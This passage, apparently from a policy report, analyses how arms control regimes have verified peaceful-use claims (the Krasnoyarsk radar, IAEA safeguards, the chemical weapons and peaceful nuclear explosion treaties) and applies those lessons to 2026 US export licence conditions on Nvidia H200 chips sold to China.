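The American assurance about the shuttle was sincere, as far as anyone knows, but it gave Moscow little new information. A government that planned to attack satellites with the shuttle would have said the same thing. Evidence is informative only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | military) / P(evidence | civilian)

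The prior odds are the odds of military use before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(evidence | military) is the chance of seeing this evidence if the use is military. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign data center does mainly military work, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. She then learns that it holds a very large number of AI chips, as would 90 percent of military sites and 80 percent of civilian ones. This multiplies her odds by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, raising them to 0.28, or a probability of about 22 percent.

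Suppose she learns instead that the defence ministry pays for nearly all the site's computing time, which would be true of 90 percent of military sites but only 2 percent of civilian ones. The ratio is 45, so the odds that the site is military rise to 11.25, a probability of about 92 percent. This evidence is much stronger than the first because it is rarer at civilian sites, though both are equally common at military ones.

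The same arithmetic applies to a civilian declaration. If the owners of 99 percent of civilian sites and 95 percent of military sites would call them civilian, the declaration lowers the analyst's estimate that a site is military only from 20 percent to 19. If false declarations carried a serious risk of exposure and punishment, so that the owners of only 30 percent of military sites would make one, the same declaration would lower the estimate to 7 percent. A declaration is therefore informative mainly when people who make false ones are likely to be caught and punished. Moscow faced no penalty for calling Buran a transport, which is one reason the label was such weak evidence.

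The results depend heavily on numbers that analysts have to guess. If defence ministries pay for most of the work at 20 percent of civilian sites, perhaps because they run their payrolls and weather forecasts there, the 92 percent in the example falls to 53 percent.

An analyst can also set the ratio to 1 by how she interprets the evidence, as the Soviet mathematicians did when they called the shuttle's civilian flights a "good cover". The other side can change the ratio by altering the evidence, as the builders of Skif-DM did when they replaced its telltale gas.

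### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

Inspectors could collect better evidence inside a facility, but states often refuse to let them in. Coe and Vaynman explain why, using a mathematical model of two rival states. One state could secretly arm, and it also decides whether to open itself to monitoring. The other can respond with force or an arms race, or offer a reward for restraint.

An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, meaning that the chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, and with simpler symbols, their condition is:

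(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

Here *p* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, *d* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *R* is the reward for keeping the agreement, *G* is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose. It includes *p* because successful arming becomes known and ends the reward too.

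With illustrative values of *p* = 0.1, *R* = 10, *G* = 50 and *c* = 1, the right side is 4, and a detection chance of one in three is enough. If the gain from cheating doubles to 100, the chance must rise to about 89 percent. A Verifier can therefore accept fairly weak checks on something of minor military value but needs nearly perfect ones where cheating would be decisive.

The second requirement is security. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, because the security requirement sets a maximum level of openness while the transparency requirement sets a minimum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

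Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and they argue that it did so because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, because Iraq had concealed weapons programmes before.

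A refusal to admit inspectors is strong evidence of cheating only if honest states seldom refuse. An honest owner has more reason to refuse when a site holds many secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are looking for, so a refusal there is weaker evidence. A commercial data center, for example, may hold the secrets of thousands of customers.

In the model, if monitoring reveals nothing militarily useful except whether the monitored state is complying, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because that state can keep granting more access without harming its security. The model also assumes that enough access will eventually make detection certain. This is reasonable for a ban on building missiles. For a promise to use computers only for civilian work, however, whether access can make detection certain is a large part of the problem.

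### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe conclude by predicting that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their end use hidden in the code. A light check would therefore reveal too little, but a deeper one would expose too much, because armed forces and companies will build AI into so many other systems that inspecting one algorithm could reveal weaknesses in the rest. They expect this problem to persist even when states understand AI's uses better. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities.

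None of the 29 episodes they studied closely resembles AI. The authors left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that merely improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. AI chips are components, and AI software mostly improves or supports other systems. The authors say that including such technologies would have made their results look stronger, since most are widely used, have civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, and are covered by no agreement. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so that history cannot show what would happen with one that governments badly wanted to limit.

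Their treatment of nuclear technology also suggests a different way to classify AI. The nuclear case concerns the capacity to produce material for bombs, which is close to a means of production. States reached an agreement by monitoring a scarce and bulky input. Large-scale AI compute has some of the same features. Although a model's code fits on a disk, the chips that train a large model fill whole buildings, and an inspector can count them.

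Coe and Vaynman explain that this helps because plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow. Monitoring them is less intrusive than monitoring weapons assembly, which is quick and could happen at many military bases. Training a very large model is more like making bomb material, while fine-tuning or running a finished model is more like assembling weapons. A limit on the size of training runs may therefore be outside the dead zone.

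A rule that the chips do only civilian work is different, because the use of AI compute scores badly on almost all of the four attributes of distinguishability. Military and civilian jobs share chips, training methods and sometimes buildings, and converting a cluster from one use to the other can take no longer than starting a new job.

Deployment is the attribute that governments could most easily change. They could keep military computing in separate buildings, as Microsoft does with the data centers it reserves for the US Department of Defense. Missile silos made military rockets easier to tell from civilian ones in a similar way, but that separation was more durable because a civilian launch pad was a poor substitute for a field of silos. A commercial data center could take over a military workload within hours, so a separate military site would show where some military work is done without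 ruling out more elsewhere.

The prediction is weakest on how much inspections would expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately hold monitoring technology constant, so their theory does not cover new ways of checking a computation without revealing its secrets. If such methods work, inspecting AI compute could become about as tolerable as inspecting a reactor. But they would not make military and civilian work any easier to tell apart. For example, a confidential check might prove that a cluster trained exactly the image-recognition model its owner declared, but that model could help a farmer count cattle from the air or an army count tanks.

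## How arms control treaties have checked peaceful-use claims

Arms control negotiators have dealt with radars, uranium, industrial chemicals and nuclear explosions that states called peaceful. They usually relied on observable rules, which limit something outsiders can measure, such as location, quantity or design, so the parties do not have to agree about purpose. The table compares four regimes that used such rules to different degrees.

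| Regime | What states declare | What others measure | What counts as a breach | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Nothing in advance about a new radar's purpose | A radar's location, direction and power | An early-warning radar that is inland or faces inward | Moscow denied a breach for six years |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the design of plants | Amounts of material, and whether plants match their designs | Diverting material to nuclear explosives or unknown purposes | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret plants and cannot enter most of Iran's |
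| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Listed chemicals above set amounts, and the plants that handle them | Chemicals and equipment on site | Holding toxic chemicals for use as weapons | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | The place, time and planned size of each explosion | The size of the explosion | Exceeding the size limits | Nobody ever used its checks |

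### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against each other's missiles. A nationwide defence would need large radars, which take years to build. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum from Nitze and Timbie to Secretary of State George Shultz, explains that both sides recognised this in 1972 and restricted radars for that reason. A state planning to break out of the treaty would have to start building its radars long before it could deploy a defence, and its rival's satellites would probably see them.

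Both countries still wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b) let them build new ones only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that a radar in that position does little to help defend the interior.

A separate rule limited the power of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, caps the product of a radar's average power in watts and its antenna area in square metres at three million. An antenna of 300 square metres emitting 10 kilowatts would be exactly at the limit. But the rule exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", and Article VI(b) covered only radars "for early warning". A radar's purpose therefore determined which of the treaty's measurable limits applied to it.

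In July 1983 the United States detected a huge phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. American analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The American representative on the ABM Treaty's consultative commission asked for construction to stop. His Soviet counterpart called the charge "groundless", according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space.

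The design did not fit that explanation. The radar looked northeast across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory and was essentially the same model as radars that Moscow acknowledged were for missile warning, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The physicist Michael Lewis pointed out in the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985) that it was ideally placed to close the last gap in the Soviet warning network but not very useful for tracking satellites. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* added that it was underpowered for that.

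The worst American suspicion was that the radar would direct interceptors in a nuclear war, but its design did not fit this well either. The radar had one face, while other Soviet ABM radars had four, and intelligence officials quoted in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* thought it was most likely for early warning. They guessed that the builders had gone inland to avoid frozen tundra. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) recounts that two Soviet arms control experts later confirmed much of this. A legal site such as Norilsk had a harsh climate and no infrastructure, and the Defence Ministry and General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money.

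In September 1987 Soviet officials showed three members of Congress around the unfinished station. The visitors thought the construction was shoddy but learned little else that was new. Shultz later said the visit had confirmed what Washington already knew, that a large phased-array radar stood there.

By then the Soviet side had privately conceded the point. Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced into the country. Katayev (1986) could reach this conclusion without settling what the radar was for. Eleven months later, six senior officials suggested to the leadership that it trade the radar against two American ones, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues,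 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. In July 1988 a Soviet negotiator was still saying in public that the station would track "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

That September the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. Foreign scientists would work there and help decide which equipment violated the treaty and had to be removed. *The Secretary's Meeting with Shevardnadze*, the State Department's record of the talks, includes Shultz's objection that even if the station did other work, the Soviet Union could easily convert it back. He said he would consider a space centre only if the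 radar itself was gone.

Nitze and Timbie then said that the Soviet Union would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and support buildings might stay if they did not make a new radar quicker to build than the treaty's drafters had expected. The United States thus rejected a civilian use that its own experts could have monitored from inside, because monitoring would not have restored the years of warning.

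In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the station was an early-warning radar and that Moscow would dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

Lewis had counted the affair as a success for the treaty, because the cheating became visible long before it could matter militarily. That seems right, although satellites took several years to find a building that Shevardnadze compared to the Egyptian pyramids. The rule on location and direction also let Washington prove a violation without proving the radar's purpose. But the rule left room for other disputes. Shultz maintained that the treaty allowed the Thule and Fylingdales radars because both sites already had radars in 1972 and modernisation was legal. The Soviet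 negotiator Viktor Karpov replied that none of the old radars had been a phased array. When Shevardnadze asked to send experts to Thule, Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". Experts could have confirmed what stood there without settling how much a state may change a radar and still call it modernised.

### What nuclear inspectors count

An early safeguards text from the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), acknowledges that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. States that received IAEA help then promised not to use that help to further "any military purpose". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 replaced this with a narrower promise. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements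 Between the Agency and States* (1972), the standard text for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, inspectors verify only that nuclear material does not go into "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices".

The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" means that a state cannot excuse an explosion by calling it peaceful. But the promise covers only explosives, so it permits some military uses. For example, a state could withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine's reactor if it told the Agency and promised not to make explosives with it. The Agency would agree to the dates and the reporting, but it would not approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Even the best-developed system for checking peaceful use therefore checks only that the material has not gone into a bomb, and does not establish that its use is civilian.

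The main method is material accountancy. For each part of a plant, over a set period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had secretly removed anything, the result would be zero. Real measurements contain errors, so the Agency states the result with its limits of accuracy.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235.

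How often inspectors must check nuclear material depends on how fast a state could turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The glossary's estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

These thresholds are partly political. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Any change is contentious because its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

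Accountancy alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. Inspectors could catch 95 percent of diversions, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, only if the missing amount were at least about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities. The Agency therefore calculates balances more often, seals containers and installs cameras, so that material cannot leave unnoticed between measurements.

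Inspectors check a plant's design by comparing the building with the operator's answers to a questionnaire about its layout, equipment and flows of material. The glossary also lists ways to fool an inspection, such as installing dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

### Iraq's undeclared plants

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* recounts that Iraq began secret work at the same site in 1982 on separating uranium isotopes with large magnets. The programme used nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, so inspectors could have missed it even if the declared accounts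 balanced exactly.

After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it had made electrical transformers, inspectors noticed that the plant had needed a huge supply of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit the declared use. Experts who had worked on magnetic separation for the American bomb project in the 1940s studied photographs of the buildings. Meanwhile, reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be the magnets for the separation process. Inspectors chased them to a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles leaving by the back gate. On 7 July 1991, under threat of further action by the Security Council, Iraq declared its enrichment work.

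At Tarmiya, electricity use exposed a false declaration because making transformers and enriching uranium need very different amounts of power. Identifying the real activity still took outside intelligence and people who recognised the process. A data center's electricity use could similarly contradict a claim that it is a warehouse, but it would be much weaker evidence against a claim that its AI work is civilian, since military AI work runs on the same chips.

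The discoveries changed what the Agency tried to verify. In work for the US Department of Energy, Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) noted that the Agency was developing ways to give assurance that a country had no undeclared nuclear activities, in addition to checking that declared material was still in place. The result was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium even after a clean-up. A country could still hide a secret plant, but it would have to keep more records, suppliers and buildings consistent with a false story.

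### Iran in 2026

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, says inspectors had been able to check only the Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) says inspectors reported the same in November for the latest quarter.

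The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) notes, but they have not seen it since June 2025. The Agency warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted.

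Some governments infer Iran's purpose from the amount of highly enriched uranium it holds. The EU has told the IAEA's Board of Governors that there is "no credible civilian justification" for so much of it. This inference has good support, because Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. A stock of AI chips supports no comparable inference. Even so, the uranium stock does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

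An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how little a declaration is worth without access. Iran told the Agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

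Iran says that normal inspections are impossible while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to keep what it learns confidential. These objections may be a pretext, but a state whose declared sites have just been bombed would have reason to worry about telling inspectors where its surviving uranium is, even if it had diverted none. Because the refusal fits both explanations, the missing measurements are needed to help tell them apart.

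If Iran let inspectors back in, they could look for the declared uranium and weigh whatever they found. They would find it much harder to work out how many centrifuges Iran has built since 2021, because nobody outside Iran has a reliable running count.

### Chemicals and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by their intended purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A fixed list of banned chemicals would have missed new poisons and outlawed useful chemicals. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

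The quantity clause gives inspectors something to measure. Thiodiglycol is used in some inks, and one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. Suppose a country's ink makers use 5 tonnes a year and one plant there has made 500. Inspectors can ask where the other 495 tonnes went, even though they cannot observe what the owner intends. An owner with an honest answer should have sales records and customers to support it.

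The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses:

- **Schedule 1** contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may have at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine or protection.
- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some commercial uses, including thiodiglycol. A plant that handles more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must be on its government's declaration, and above ten tonnes it becomes liable to routine inspection.
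- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a raw material for plastics. Countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants to look for scheduled chemicals that the operator has not reported and to check that the equipment and records match the declaration. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused.

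Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The OPCW oversaw its removal and destruction. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The sarin attacks suggested that Syria's declaration had been incomplete or that it had made more. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules, so Syria had no duty to declare its chlorine stocks. The chlorine became a chemical weapon under Article II when the air force intended to drop it on people. This purpose test therefore covered an act that the schedules did not, but investigators could apply it with confidence only after the attack.

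A purpose test gives even less protection without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test but no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

### Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions for civil engineering. They tried to dig craters and release natural gas, and Soviet engineers used several explosions to put out burning gas wells. The explosive used in such projects is essentially a nuclear bomb. When India carried out its first nuclear test in May 1974, it described the explosion as peaceful, but this reassured few foreign governments.

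In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. They left peaceful explosions to a separate treaty. If that treaty had allowed explosions above 150 kilotons, a weapons laboratory could have tested a bigger bomb by calling it excavation, and no measurement of the blast would have shown whether it was a weapons test.

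The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 removed the temptation to call a weapons test peaceful in order to exceed the limit on its size. It applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to every individual explosion outside the weapons test sites. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful application and had to take place at the weapons test sites.

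Digging a canal would take a row of explosions in quick succession, so the treaty allowed groups of explosions, no more than five seconds apart, with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismographs might be unable to separate the individual blasts, so a state could have hidden one very large explosion among several small ones. The treaty therefore gave the other side a right to send observers whenever a group's planned combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons. The observers could measure each explosion's yield by placing a cable in the ground near the explosive and recording how fast the shock wave crushed it. Neither side would have to explain its plans for the canal or reveal the design of the explosive.

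Nobody ever used these arrangements, because the treaty came into force only in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion and 17 years after the last American one. The treaty's logic is sound, but it has no record of detecting cheating or confirming that a state complied.

The matching 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests did produce a dispute, which shows that compliance with even a numerical limit can be hard to verify. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded it, but many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looks larger from far away. In 1988 each government measured one test at the other's site to compare their methods.

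### Replacing purpose or supporting it

Observable rules can replace a purpose test or supply evidence for one. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty used them as a replacement, so a 200-kiloton explosion broke the treaty whatever its purpose. Purpose remains the legal test under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its rules on quantities and declarations help inspectors judge whether a stated purpose is believable.

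Replacing a test of purpose with a test of observable features makes a breach easier to prove. Katayev's note is the best evidence of this, because even an official on the accused side could see that the antenna faced the wrong way. The drawback is that states must also give up some harmless projects. In 1987 the United States found that the Soviet Union had moved components of an ABM radar from a test range to Gomel, in Belarus, which the treaty prohibited. American officials considered this a minor matter, and Soviet officials showed inspectors their plans for the site. The national security adviser, Colin Powell, still insisted that the issue was the radar's location and not its purpose. He had a reason, since many small radars could add up to a real defence.

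A rule of this kind also permits harmful activity below its limit. Both superpowers went on developing nuclear weapons with tests of less than 150 kilotons. The drafters accepted this because the treaty aimed to restrict the largest tests. The value of a similar rule for AI would also depend on how much of the danger lies above its limit.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the limit. The ABM Treaty's drafters picked radars because they took longer to build than the other parts of a missile defense system. Nuclear safeguards concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. Krasnoyarsk also shows why exceptions are dangerous. A rule that limited the size of computing clusters "except for scientific research" would give every owner of a large cluster a reason to call it scientific, and the parties would be arguing about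 purpose again.

### How AI compute differs from uranium

Material accountancy works because a state that puts uranium in a bomb cannot also show it to an inspector. A chip used for a military job can still be counted afterward, so a count of chips would show only whether any were missing, not what they had been used for.

A Verifier could try to account for chip time instead, by comparing the total used by declared jobs with what the chips could have done. Measurement error causes the same problem as at a large plutonium plant. If the Verifier could estimate the work done at a site with 100,000 chips only to within 5 percent, the uncertainty would equal the output of 5,000 chips, enough for a good deal of military work. Even an exact match would not show that the work was civilian, because a declared job can be military.

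Computing also has no obvious equivalent of a significant quantity. The figure of 25 kilograms for uranium-235 rests on the physics of a chain reaction, which does not change. The computing power needed for a militarily useful model depends on the task and falls as developers find more efficient methods. Governments could still agree on a threshold, as they did for chemicals, but they would have to keep revising it, and each revision would reopen the political argument that Moore describes for plutonium.

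Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes involve steps with little peaceful use, such as enriching uranium to 90 percent or filling shells with nerve agent. An inspector who finds one of these steps has strong evidence of a weapons programme. Training a military AI model involves no such step, because civilian training uses the same operations.

Data centers can also be converted faster than nuclear material. The shortest conversion time in the IAEA's table is about a week, while a data center can switch to a different task within hours. Shultz rejected a proposal to make the Krasnoyarsk radar a space center because the Soviet Union could have turned it back into a warning radar. A large civilian data center always presents the same problem, and governments are unlikely to dismantle their data centers to solve it.

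AI compute shares two features with the technologies that treaties have managed to limit. First, the largest sites take a long time to build, need a lot of power and are visible from above, much like the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Second, a rule about how many chips a site may hold, or where large sites may be built, would give a Verifier something definite to check.

The other shared feature is a small number of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those made outside China. An inspector could compare the suppliers' sales records with the chips a country declares. This check might have exposed part of Iraq's secret programme, because some of its unreported uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, where exporters would have had records. It would have missed the uranium Iraq extracted from its own phosphate ore, just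 as foreign suppliers' records would miss chips a country makes for itself.

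## Civilian-use conditions on AI chips and models today

The American licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China limit the chips' speed and the number sold, both of which can be observed. The licences also depend on the chips' purpose, through a promise that no armed force will use the chips.

Until late 2025, the US Commerce Department refused by default to license chips this powerful for export to China. On 8 December, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the policy into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now judges each application on its merits, provided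 that the exporter makes a set of certifications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

### One licence from application to shipment

To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia must show that the chip is slow enough to qualify. A chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes, and the score must be below 21,000. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A separate limit covers how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory.

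Nvidia must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that the H200s it sends to China have in total no more than half the computing power of those it has shipped to customers in the United States. Company records can support both claims. But these conditions protect American supply, and Nvidia could meet both even if every chip it sent to China went to an army.

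Nvidia, rather than the Chinese buyer, must also certify that the chips are not for a "military end use" or a "military end user". The export regulations define a military end use roughly as putting an item into military equipment or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Military end users include armed forces, national police, government intelligence agencies and anyone who works to support a military end use. Nvidia must rule out the chips' use in military intelligence work and in nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons as well.

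These definitions handle some difficult cases well. An army that uses the chips only for payroll is still a military end user, and a civilian company that uses them to design missiles has a military end use. The definitions are much less clear about a company that trains an image-recognition model for farmers and sells it to the army a year later. That company could have been honest when it signed Nvidia's certification.

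The buyer must tell Nvidia how it screens its own customers, and Nvidia passes this on to BIS. Nvidia must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list the cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A Chinese cloud company may have thousands of such customers, and new ones can sign up every day. BIS would therefore learn about a military customer only if the cloud company recognised it and reported it truthfully.

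The rule also covers models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass on the weights of these models to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a military user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. This is unusually ambitious, since most export conditions apply to the exported item. Read literally, the rule would stop Alibaba, which rents out computing and publishes the weights of its Qwen models, from publishing a model trained on H200s without permission. The rule does not mention open publication or specify how officials would determine which chips were used to train a model.

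Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment for processing speed, memory and connections to other chips. The laboratory could catch Nvidia shipping something faster than the licence allows, but it does not check who will use the chips.

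The rule requires no inspection after delivery. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, which may but need not include site visits. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies calculate such figures by formula, and a real application surely takes longer, but the estimate suggests that BIS did not expect the new certifications to require much investigation.

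### Visits by export officers

BIS can still use its general end-use checks, which cover many kinds of exports. Before approving a licence, its officials may visit a buyer to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. After delivery, they may return to check whether the goods are there. Export control officers posted to American embassies and consulates do much of this work, with help from other embassy staff and from agents on short trips. At a data center, an officer could compare serial numbers with the shipping papers, inspect the racks and ask what the chips are used for.

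American officials have no authority to inspect a building in another country without the host government's consent. Under a 2004 agreement between the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce, the ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend, so the buyer has some warning. Unlike American export officers in China, international nuclear inspectors have a treaty right to enter declared sites, although Iran has shown that a state can still refuse them.

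BIS can apply pressure when a foreign government prevents a check. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which makes trading with the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which for most purposes cuts it off from American technology. The policy seems to have worked. China became more willing to arrange visits, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies and institutions from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

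The delay matters more for computing than for most exports. Some early H200 licences allowed 75,000 chips. Each can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for the full 120 days, they would perform:

75,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 15 times the amount that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. A buyer could train a large model and copy it elsewhere before its government had to choose between letting in an inspector and having the buyer blacklisted.

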